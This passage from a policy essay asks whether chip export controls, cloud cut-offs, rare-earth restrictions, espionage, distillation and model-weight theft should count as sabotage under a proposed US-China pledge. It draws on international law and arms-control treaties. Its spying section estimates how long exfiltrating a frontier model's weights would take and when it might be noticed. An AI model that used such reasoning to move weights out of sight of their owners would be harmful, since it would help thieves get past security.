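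The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than one would expect from this arithmetic. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer Anthropic, puts the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes and stopping distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lower figure of up to nine months. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants the government to restrict, so its higher figure warrants some caution.

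Enforcement has also been poor. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculate that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have ended up in China. Rhodium Group expects policy to stay between its two scenarios, partly because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation.

### Restrictions on people

The October 2022 rules also apply to expertise. They bar "US persons", including American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. Servicing a machine counts as support. Within days, American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese chip factories, and the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Some senior people in the Chinese industry held American passports and had to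 choose between their jobs and their citizenship. In 2023 the bureau exempted most employees of companies from the United States and allied countries, so the ban now falls mainly on Americans employed by Chinese firms.

Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have links to institutions that the US government connects to the Chinese military. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as exporting it to that engineer's country, and may need a licence. Visa policy has been erratic. In May 2025 the State Department promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

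China's talent restrictions mostly stop people from leaving, and outsiders know of them largely through press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the deal.

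Hardly anyone would call a Chinese travel ban on China's own citizens an attack on American AI, although American laboratories depend heavily on researchers born in China. The US-persons rule comes closer to an attack, because it can remove a factory's American engineers within days. But the factory had no right to keep those engineers, who could have resigned at any time. Both policies are better classed as denial measures. A pledge that treated them as sabotage would bind Beijing as well as Washington, and it would presumably also cover China's restrictions on rare earth exports, which Beijing used in 2025 to retaliate against American controls.

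### The argument that denial is equivalent to sabotage

The case for treating the denial of chips as sabotage has three premises: governments impose chip controls to delay a rival, the controls can cause a longer delay than a cyberattack would, and delay is what matters to the victim. If all three are true, a government that gives up hacking but keeps its controls has given up the less effective of two ways to delay its rival.

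There is good evidence that the controls are meant to cause delay. In its summary of the November rule, the bureau predicts that the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American chip controls and industrial policy as a joint effort to "push China back as far as possible".

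Officials say the controls are instead meant to keep advanced AI out of Chinese weapons and spying. The exemption for recommender systems fits that account, since a government that wanted to hurt all Chinese AI would not have offered it. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, disputes the official reason, arguing that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military and that no army would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. Both motives are probably real. The same model can write advertisements and look for weaknesses in a power grid, so a government that fears the second use has to delay the whole model. But wanting to delay a rival's AI does not by itself make an act sabotage.

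The second premise compares forecasts of the controls' effects with guesses about sabotage, because there is no well-documented case of a state sabotaging an AI project. An attack on a data centre's cooling might delay a laboratory by weeks, and losing model weights without a backup might delay it by months. Stuxnet is estimated to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme by between a few months and about two years. If the controls add nine months or more to China's lag, they cause a longer delay than most cyberattacks plausibly could.

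Controls work slowly, however, and their target can adapt. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that they can delay Chinese progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. An attacker can also choose when to strike, and two weeks lost just before a rival finishes a decisive model could matter more than a year of slower growth in its chip supply. So the premise is probably true of total delay, but less clearly true of the delay a government would care most about.

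The third premise is the weakest. A laboratory that can't import chips knows what has happened, and it can train smaller models, buy domestic chips or lobby for a change in the rules. If it instead finds an intruder in its training run, it doesn't know which of its results it can trust, and its government doesn't know what else the intruder has reached. Officials may then fear that an attack has begun and retaliate against the wrong country. A no-sabotage pledge is supposed to reduce this risk, which export controls hardly create.

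The premise would also turn ordinary competition into a breach of the pledge, since hiring away a rival's best engineer delays it too.

Controls may still make real sabotage more likely. The Cairo Review warns that a government that thinks its rival is about to win may consider attacking data centres, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced American chips. A defender of the pledge can say that controls are not sabotage and still worry that the controls will give China a reason to break it.

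### Three replies in defence of controls

Defenders of the controls usually reply that nobody has a right to buy. This argument works well for goods the government owns, but the US government doesn't own the chips. Nvidia wants to sell them, and so do many foreign companies bound by the same rules. A Malaysian data-centre owner, for example, may have paid for American chips and found a Chinese tenant for them. Blocking a deal between two other parties needs more justification than refusing to sell something of your own.

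Another reply is that controls are public and reversible. They are more public than a computer worm; the November rule, for example, appeared in the Federal Register with an invitation to comment until 19 January 2027. But the department has imposed some restrictions privately. In 2025 it used letters to individual companies to limit sales of chip-design software and of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for China.

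Governments also can and do reverse controls. In September 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended the change about six weeks later as part of a trade truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the pause until 10 January 2027. But a buyer that later gets a licence does not recover the months of waiting. Controls are also useful for bargaining because they can be reversed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. So Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has spoken for Washington on the AI dialogue with Beijing, also runs a department that writes chip controls.

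The last reply is that controls do not involve entering anyone's systems. This is true of refusing a licence, and it is the main reason a refusal is unlikely to start a war by accident. But the lack of entry doesn't prove that a refusal is harmless, or even that it isn't sabotage, because some sabotage doesn't require entry either.

### Economic pressure in international law

The closest judicial precedent is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. In its campaign against Nicaragua's left-wing government, the United States had ended economic aid, reduced the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent and then banned all trade with it. It had also mined Nicaraguan harbours and attacked oil installations. The court ruled that the mining and the attacks were unlawful uses of force, but that the economic measures did not breach the customary rule against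 intervening in another state's affairs. It thus treated refusing to trade with a country differently from damaging its infrastructure, although both served the same purpose in one campaign.

The court said in its judgment that a state may stop trading with another when it likes, unless a treaty or another specific legal duty requires it to continue. It found that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship and commerce that the United States had signed with Nicaragua in 1956. China can make a similar argument, because members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to restrict exports by quota or licence, with an exception for essential security interests. China filed a complaint there against the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that its national security was not for the organisation to judge.

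At the 1945 San Francisco conference that drew up the United Nations Charter, Brazil proposed that the ban on the threat or use of force should also cover economic measures. The delegations rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 2. Lawyers generally infer from this that an embargo is not "force" in the Charter's sense. The vote doesn't show that every embargo is lawful, and it doesn't help define "sabotage", a word the Charter does not use.

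By contrast, the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote, forbids states to use economic measures to coerce another state into subordinating "the exercise of its sovereign rights" or to secure advantages from it. General Assembly declarations don't by themselves bind states, but the court in the Nicaragua case treated this one as evidence of customary law.

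Whether chip controls violate the declaration depends on what Washington wants. If it only wants China to have fewer chips, it isn't asking for a concession, so it is hard to say what it is coercing China to do. If it offers to lift a control in exchange for rare earths or a trade deal, the control looks much more like coercion. Arguing that controls are not sabotage because they are reversible therefore strengthens the case that they are coercion, since a reversible control is one Washington can offer to lift.

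### Stopping repairs and cutting off rented computers

Some export controls affect equipment a rival already uses. Chinese factories own many deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The machines can run for decades, but they need spare parts, software updates and skilled adjustment, much of which only the manufacturer can provide. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to close loopholes in the controls on selling and servicing these machines.

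A machine works as well the day after it loses its maintenance contract as it did the day before. It deteriorates later, from wear that the manufacturer's servicing had held off, so ending the service looks more like withdrawing help than breaking something. But the buyer paid tens of millions of dollars for a machine it could expect to keep running, and became dependent on one supplier by doing so. A pledge could reasonably treat an order to abandon an existing service contract as functional interference, and a refusal to allow a new one as a denial measure. It would have to say so explicitly, because under the Nicaragua judgment a state needs a treaty commitment or a similar duty before it must let trade continue, and a contract between two companies is probably not enough.

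Rented computing power raises the harder problem. Under the November rule, a data centre that already served large Chinese customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect its future supply of chips, but in practice the rule may lead it to evict its Chinese tenants. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centres with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have frozen loans for related projects. Morrison Foerster says the bureau's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful are contestable.

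Of all the chip controls, the one closest to sabotage is forcing a cloud operator to cut off a current customer. If the American government makes an operator in Malaysia close a Chinese developer's account halfway through a training run, the developer loses something it was using, under a contract that both parties wanted to continue. A cloud provider that stops by choice resembles McMahan's boy, who takes his own finger out of the dike. In the Malaysian case, the American government resembles someone who pulls the boy away. It has some claim to do this, because the chips came from the United States on conditions. But it has less authority over a Malaysian company than over an American one, and the developer never agreed to those conditions.

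With 90 days' notice, a developer can download its data and model weights, finish a run or move to other machines. If it loses access overnight, it may also lose work. Washington can impose an abrupt cut-off. Its order to Anthropic in June 2026 took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). That order wasn't aimed only at China, and companies everywhere lost models they had built products on, but a government that wanted to disrupt a rival's laboratories could use the same power. A pledge could let states end services but require a notice period and the return of the customer's data. Washington would give up little, and the pledge would remove the part of a cut-off that most resembles an attack.

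### Controls as a condition of restraint

Some Americans who want AI development to slow down also want tighter chip controls. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In the same essay, he asks Washington to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, off the Chinese market and to act against smuggling and remote access (reported in Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

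Rhodium Group sums up the reasoning this way: the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. A country 12 months ahead can pause for about 12 months before a rival moving at a constant speed catches up, so controls that widen the lead allow a longer pause. On this view, a pledge broad enough to ban chip controls would make everyone less safe, because the United States would feel it had to race.

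The argument depends on the United States using a longer lead to be more cautious, but chip controls don't require this. A government with a two-year lead might just as easily use it to pull further ahead. The argument would also fail in the long run if Huang is right that controls speed up China's chip industry, because the United States would get a pause now but shrink its later lead. China could instead slow down by agreement. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary by the foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands, calls for "reciprocal Chinese restraint". If China offered restraint that others could verify, controls would no longer be the only way to get it.

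No such offer exists for now, and the Americans most willing to slow down are among those least likely to sign a pledge that gives up chip controls. Their reasoning is unlikely to appeal to Beijing, because China would have to accept a lasting disadvantage so that the United States could feel safe enough to be careful.

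## China's case that chip controls are containment

China's government responded to the November rule within a day. On 17 November 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for applying American law to foreigners abroad, such as the owner of a Malaysian data centre. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day in a statement that appears in English in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

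The ministry said the countermeasures would protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", which Chinese officials routinely group together. If development ranks with sovereignty, another country's policy that slows China's growth is a serious injury to China, even if nobody has interfered with anything on Chinese soil.

The ministry also complained that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi, but did not say which part. Beijing has therefore already accused Washington of going back on a leaders' understanding by restricting chips, and it could do so again under a pledge that did not mention chip controls.

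### Coercion, blockade, containment and sabotage

Guo spoke of coercion but named no concession that Washington was demanding. He had used a similar phrase in April when answering American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories, not about chip exports, according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). When American officials talked in July of sanctions over distillation, the commerce ministry called it "AI hegemony", China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported. These terms show how strongly Beijing objects, but they do not make clear which rule it thinks Washington has broken.

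"Blockade" sounds more warlike in English than in Chinese. The usual Chinese word, 封锁, can mean a naval blockade, but it is also the ordinary word for a technology embargo. When the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning condemned a "malicious blockade and crackdown" in November 2024, she was not claiming that the United States had used force. Global Times reported the remark as her response to news that the Biden administration was planning more chip restrictions. In July 2026, Chow quoted a milder demand from the Chinese embassy in Washington that the United States "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies".

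Containment is China's broadest charge. Xi said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. According to the Chinese account of his meeting with Biden that November, he said that stifling China's technological progress was a move to contain its development and "deprive the Chinese people of their right to development". Neither ministry used the word "containment" in its statement of 17 November 2026, perhaps because Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen.

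The charge of containment concerns the purpose behind many policies, so no single licence refusal can confirm or refute it. American leaders also deny it. Biden said in Hanoi in September 2023, "I don't want to contain China," and his administration tightened the chip controls the following month. He may well have meant it, since he regarded the controls as a narrow security measure. Two governments could therefore both renounce containment without changing any export rules.

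None of these officials called the controls sabotage of Chinese AI. The commerce ministry came closest in its November statement, which said the American measures 破坏 (*pohuai*) market rules and the international trade order, according to the Chinese text published by National Business Daily. A ministry spokesperson had said much the same in June, according to Xinhua. Global Times translates the verb as "undermine", which is fair, but it can also mean "damage" or "wreck" and is a standard Chinese word for sabotage.

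Both statements apply the verb to the trade order, not to a laboratory. But a joint pledge would need a Chinese text, and if the translators chose *pohuai*, Washington would be promising not to do to laboratories what the Chinese commerce ministry already says US chip controls do to the trade order. The pledge could avoid this problem by listing the prohibited acts instead of relying on a single verb in each language.

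### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

China has made its case in legal terms once, in a complaint it filed at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists the claims in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. The main claims rest on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which requires members to treat one another alike (Article I) and has a rule against export restrictions (Article XI). China also invoked the agreements on services, investment and intellectual property.

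*China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) quotes China's argument that the American practices were "trade protectionism in nature". That description is odd, because protectionism usually shelters domestic producers and these rules deprive American chipmakers of a large market. China had argued more convincingly at a WTO meeting the month before that the United States was dictating export policy to other countries and trespassing on their sovereign rights. China did not present the controls as a hostile act against its AI projects in either argument.

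The United States replied to China's complaint that national security was not a matter for the WTO, according to RTHK's *China starts WTO action against US chip curbs* (2022). USTR repeated this in its letter about Taiwan's request to join the consultations. A WTO panel might not have accepted that argument. Days before China filed, a panel had rejected the American security defence of Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs because the United States had not imposed them "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Washington dismissed that ruling. Its defence of the chip controls would be stronger, because WTO rules also exempt trade in goods that supply a military establishment, even indirectly.

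No WTO panel has ruled on either side's argument. USTR still lists the case as pending, and its latest entries date from February 2023. China could have requested a panel after 60 days of failed consultations, but it had little to gain. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear a case since December 2019, so the United States could have blocked a ruling against it by appealing. A ruling that read the security exception narrowly might also have constrained China's own export controls.

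### Rules that China has already proposed

Beijing has tried several times to put its view of technological dependence into international rules. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN General Assembly a draft *International Code of Conduct for Information Security*. Like a no-sabotage pledge, the code was voluntary and had no enforcement.

Under the fourth item, states would have promised to prevent others from using "core technologies and other advantages" to undermine a country's "independent control" of its information technology. This arguably covers both a supplier that cuts off a dependent customer and one that hides a function in its equipment. The drafters did not say which they had in mind. "Sabotage" appears only in the next item, which concerns the right of states to protect their infrastructure from "threats, disturbance, attack and sabotage". The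 drafters thus treated the abuse of a technological advantage as separate from sabotage, but wanted one code to cover both.

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the original four sponsors in submitting a revised version of the code to the UN (*Letter dated 9 January 2015*, 2015). All six belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping led by China and Russia. McKune's *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2015) traces the code's concern with "dominance" to earlier Russian proposals. The sponsors treated a dominant state's control of technology supply chains as a threat to other countries' security. McKune thinks Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had made that complaint more credible. She objects to the code because she thinks it would help governments justify censorship and weaken human rights law. Western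 governments therefore had ample reason to reject it, regardless of their view of the technology clause.

Later in 2015, experts from 20 states, including the United States and China, agreed on a narrower set of norms. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) recommended that no state conduct or support activity that "intentionally damages or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure". It also recommended that states protect the integrity of supply chains, but the accompanying warning was about malicious tools and hidden functions, not embargoes. The group only "noted" the code of conduct.

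China's acceptance of these norms is the best available evidence that Beijing can accept a rule against impairment that doesn't also ban denial. China still says it fully observes the resulting framework. But the norms are voluntary, they cover only critical infrastructure, and China accepted them seven years before the United States restricted its access to AI chips.

China returned to supply chains in September 2020 with the *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), just after the United States had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. China proposed that states maintain "an open, secure and stable supply chain" and that companies not exploit "users' dependence on their products". In *International Governance Process in Cyberspace*, Zhang, then vice-president of a government-affiliated research institute in Beijing, reads the supply-chain clause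 as a demand that states stop disrupting supply chains on the pretext of national security. An outside reading cited in CADE's *China proposes Global Initiative on Data Security* is that the initiative reflects China's fear of losing access to Western technology. The Chinese and outside readings thus agree about the aim, but the wording is less clear, because an American official could defend export controls by pointing to the word "secure".

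The *Global AI Governance Initiative* comes closer to a ban on chip controls than any other Chinese proposal. Xi announced it in October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip rules. In it, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

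Yet the initiative contains no clause against hacking or damaging another country's AI projects. The hostile acts it mentions are mostly misuses of AI, such as spreading disinformation. If Chinese diplomats started from the initiative when negotiating a no-sabotage pledge, they would first seek to cover obstruction through trade, and someone else would have to propose adding sabotage.

### Why Beijing could call the pledge unequal

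No Chinese official is known to have applied these complaints to a no-sabotage pledge, but one could do so by pointing to the two countries' different leverage. China doesn't make chips that American laboratories need, so if it wanted to slow American AI, it might have to hack a data centre, recruit an insider or tamper with equipment. A pledge against those acts would hold both countries to the same terms, but it would prohibit China's most likely ways of slowing its rival while still allowing America's main one, chip controls.

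China's argument is stronger if MAIM is right, because China would be giving up the threat of sabotage that is supposed to restrain the leading country, while the United States kept using export controls to lengthen its lead. The argument requires only that the controls work and that the pledge would protect the country imposing them, so it holds even if the controls are justified and don't count as sabotage.

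The United States once made this argument. In 1856 the European powers agreed in the Declaration of Paris to abolish privateering, the licensing of private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. The Americans had a small navy and expected to rely on privateers in a war. William Marcy, the secretary of state, pointed out that the rule would disarm weak naval powers while the Royal Navy could keep seizing merchant ships. He offered to sign if the declaration also protected private property from capture by navies. Britain refused, and the United States did not sign. Five years later, when Confederate privateers were attacking Northern ships, Washington offered to sign the original text, but no agreement was reached.

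In 1856 the US Secretary of State, William Marcy, offered to give up privateering if other powers agreed that their navies would not seize private property at sea, except contraband. He asked for this as a separate promise, without claiming that a navy was a kind of privateer. Beijing could likewise ask for limits on chip controls in return for a pledge not to sabotage rival AI, without insisting that refusing an export licence is sabotage.

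### What China would also give up, and what it would keep

American officials would probably answer first that the controls are meant to keep AI out of China's military. If true, this responds to the charge of containment but not to the charge of inequality, because a pledge that didn't cover chip controls would favour the United States just as much whatever their purpose.

A better reply is that sabotage isn't mainly a Chinese weapon. In its 2025 white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the Chinese government complains of long-standing foreign "cyber infiltration, espionage, and attacks" and accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of targeting other nations' critical infrastructure. Most investigators also attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. If American hackers are at least as capable as Chinese ones, a ban on sabotage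 would protect Chinese laboratories from a serious threat. China might still think it was getting too little in return, but both countries would be giving up sabotage.

China also has denial measures. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. In October it announced far wider controls, including a rule covering goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials were to decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. The reach of the rule on foreign-made goods is hard to distinguish from that of the long-arm jurisdiction Guo condemned a year later. China suspended the October controls within weeks as its part of the 2025 trade truce.

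Beijing also restricts technology exports. It added personalised recommendation algorithms to its control list in 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok, and in 2023 it banned the export of technology for making rare earth magnets. Its Export Control Law protects "national security and interests", a phrase at least as broad as the American concept of national security, which Chinese spokespeople accuse Washington of overstretching. The law also allows China to retaliate against countries that abuse export controls.

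These measures weaken the claim that a pledge limited to sabotage would leave China without leverage. But a rare earth embargo hurts carmakers and weapons factories as well as chip plants, so it is a clumsy way to slow an AI laboratory. It may be more useful for forcing Washington to relax its own controls, which is roughly how China used it in 2025.

Chinese officials do not object to export controls as such. According to Steptoe's *China's First White Paper on Export Controls*, the government was building up its own system while opposing "abuse" by others, including discriminatory restrictions and double standards. Beijing can defend its rare earth rules as legitimate licensing or as retaliation for American abuse. But Washington also calls its own controls legitimate, and the WTO has not treated China's more favorably. In 2014 it ruled against Chinese export quotas on rare earths under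 Article XI, the article on which China now relies. China had defended those quotas on conservation grounds, not security grounds.

A broad pledge is impractical because neither government would make it. Beijing would have to give up its rare earth controls, and an American president could not prevent Congress from passing new chip laws. These are good reasons not to count trade policy as "sabotage."

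The US and China can still bargain over trade policy, as they did in the 2025 truce. That truce is due to end in January, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Marcy's kind of bargain could therefore consist of a pledge against sabotage and a separate, temporary deal on chips and rare earths. However, the trade deal could lapse while the pledge remained, leaving China once again without a deal on chips.

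### The same quarrel in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

States have argued for decades about whether a security agreement should limit what its members withhold from one another. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but Article X also gives member states the right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Under the same article, they must implement the treaty in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.

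Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, goes further by barring parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and that impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. It also requires parties to review their existing trade regulations to make them consistent with the treaty.

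The dispute concerns the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western governments that coordinate their export controls. It began in 1985, after Iraq used imported materials to make chemical weapons for its war with Iran. Members require licences to export chemicals, microbes and equipment that have ordinary industrial uses but could also help someone make a weapon. Iran, China, India and others objected that a country which had renounced such weapons and joined the treaty should not have to meet additional conditions set by a club it did not belong to.

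In August 1992, as negotiators were completing the Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia's ambassador offered a compromise on behalf of the Australia Group. Its members would review their export controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the treaty. The offer helped secure agreement. The group kept its controls after the convention took effect in 1997. It argued that they were compatible with Article XI because they helped members meet another treaty obligation, never to assist anyone in making chemical weapons, but critics thought the group had gone back on its word.

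Efforts to resolve the matter under the biological convention did no better. From 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added inspections, and several developing countries also wanted it to limit export controls. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. It objected mainly that inspections would expose secrets without catching cheats, but it also worried about the effect on export controls. In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose tasks include working on a mechanism for cooperation under Article X.

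The wording of both treaties establishes that peaceful trade is a legitimate concern and that a supplier must not help a weapons programme. It doesn't establish who decides whether a particular refusal to supply prevents such help or violates the commitment to peaceful trade. Exporting governments still decide for themselves, over the objections of importing governments that cite the articles against them. Both treaties have survived this dispute, so an unresolved quarrel over denial need not wreck an agreement on something else.

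China has since extended the argument to technology in general. In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office "opposes the use of export controls as a tool for decoupling". It also cites a resolution on peaceful uses of technology that China first brought to the General Assembly in 2021, and describes support for it as overwhelming, though the United States and most of its allies voted against it. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, and it urges the Australia Group to honour its commitments on peaceful trade rather than disband.

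Chinese chemical firms, unlike Chinese AI companies, can point to international inspections when they ask exporters to trust them. According to the white paper, inspectors had visited Chinese sites 701 times under the chemical convention by the end of 2024, and 508 of those visits were to civilian industrial facilities. No inspectors visit AI laboratories, and a declaratory pledge would not change that. If a pledge borrowed the language of Article XI, Beijing could cite it whenever Washington refused a chip licence, but Washington could reply that it had no way of knowing what the chips were for.

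## Spying and the theft of model weights

Without inspections, a government has to spy on a rival's AI projects to learn how advanced they are. An intelligence service can watch a project, copy its model weights, or distill the finished model by training another model on its answers. None of these acts breaks anything, so none is sabotage under the impairment test. But each causes the owner a different loss, and one of these losses is serious enough that some strategists call the act sabotage anyway.

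### What the owner loses

Spying on a rival includes photographing its sites by satellite, intercepting its messages and paying informants. According to The New York Times, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read staff discussions about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, so OpenAI lost only secrecy. A rival that reads such messages can avoid repeating some failed experiments and also learns where the project is easiest to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

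Copying the weights is harder, partly because the files are so large. The next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.AI has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, the model would fill 6 terabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could send it out in about 13 hours. If the owner capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take nearly eight weeks, during which someone might notice it. The thief would then need about 75 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold the model in memory.

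The owner of a stolen model may lose the head start that came from having the model to itself. The theft also makes the owner somewhat less safe, because anyone with the weights can use them to find inputs that make the model misbehave, then try those inputs on the owner's public version.

A distiller imitates a model without access to its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the new model's work and use the grades as rewards in further training. The result is an approximation that is best at the skills the questions covered. The original model's owner keeps its model and usually collects a fee, but loses part of its head start.

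### Why restraint agreements usually leave spying alone

Most countries punish foreign spies under their own laws and send spies abroad themselves. International law has no general rule against spying in peacetime. According to Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, peacetime cyber espionage by states "does not per se violate international law", though the method used might. Most of the manual's lawyers thought that a state's agent violates another country's sovereignty by entering it and copying files there without permission, but not by hacking the same files from the agent's own country.

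The lawyers also considered whether a remote theft could be unlawful solely because its consequences were grave. Most thought it could not, but a few disagreed and gave the theft of nuclear launch codes as an example. Someone who expects AGI to decide the balance of power might argue that stealing its weights would be just as grave, but would be relying on a minority opinion.

Spying can also make a rivalry safer. In the late 1950s many people in Washington believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the country, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage would make MAIM more stable. A government that can tell a dangerous project from a data centre running consumer chatbots has less reason to attack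 the data centre. They also favour inspections, possibly by AI systems that examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory is building a destabilising model.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and also protected some observation. In Article XII, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" or deliberately hide from them. The phrase mainly meant satellites, along with radars and listening posts. The treaty did not define it, and the US government did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. The treaty protected only observation that respected "generally recognized principles of international law". This included satellites, but not human agents, whom both countries went on arresting, or spy planes like the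 U-2 that Soviet forces shot down over their territory in 1960.

Two governments could add a promise like the one made in 1972 to a no-sabotage pledge and agree not to blind the satellites that watch their data centres. This would reveal less than the 1972 promise did. A satellite can show how big a data centre is and give some idea of how much power it uses, but from above, training a dangerous model looks much like answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, a spy would probably have to get into the developer's network, where the weights may also be within reach. Photographing a missile silo carries no similar risk of theft. Copying the 1972 promise not to hide would also be a mistake, because the security that protects weights also hides what a laboratory is doing. Beijing or Washington could then complain whenever a laboratory improved its security.

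### Whether stealing weights is sabotage

The argument for leaving weight theft out of the definition of sabotage is that the owner's model still works after the theft. Even writers who are very hostile to Beijing often distinguish theft from sabotage. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, an advocacy paper from the America First Policy Institute, lists distillation, direct theft and sabotage as separate Chinese methods.

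The opposing argument is that a government values a frontier model largely because its rivals don't have one, so theft destroys much of that value even though the model still works. A developer may spend billions of dollars on a lead of a few months, which a thief can end in a day. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree, at least in part. Their example of an escalation ladder puts the theft of weights under covert sabotage, next to attacks that degrade training runs, and puts reading a developer's messages one rung lower, under espionage. They don't explain the choice, and their description of covert sabotage in the text mentions only tampering and degrading. Theft is also an odd way to stop a dangerous project, because afterwards two states have the model instead of one.

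A better reason to worry about weight theft is that the victim may mistake it for the start of an attack. But the victim could make the same mistake about any intruder who gets near the weights, including one who only wanted to look around.

Suppose an intruder copies a laboratory's weights and then deletes the original. Under the impairment test, these are separate acts. The copying is theft, and the deletion is a destructive attack if the laboratory has no backup. If it has one, the deletion is only functional interference, which the engineers may undo in an afternoon. Even then, the pledge would forbid the deletion and allow the copying, although the laboratory would rather lose an afternoon's work than have its model stolen.

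A test based on the owner's lead would cover both acts, since copying ends the lead and deletion can put the owner behind. This test is closer to what the owner would complain about, but it would also cover ordinary competition, such as hiring away an engineer. A pledge would have to exclude such competition. The obvious way is to count only theft, but then the drafters could name theft directly instead of using the test. Even Hendrycks and colleagues treat deletion as a further step, placing "deleting code" on the overt rung above stolen weights.

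If the deletion leaves the thief with the only surviving copy, an accused government might say that it had not permanently erased anything, because the data still exists and the thief could give it back. A pledge could prevent this argument by making the test whether the owner can still use the weights, instead of whether a copy survives.

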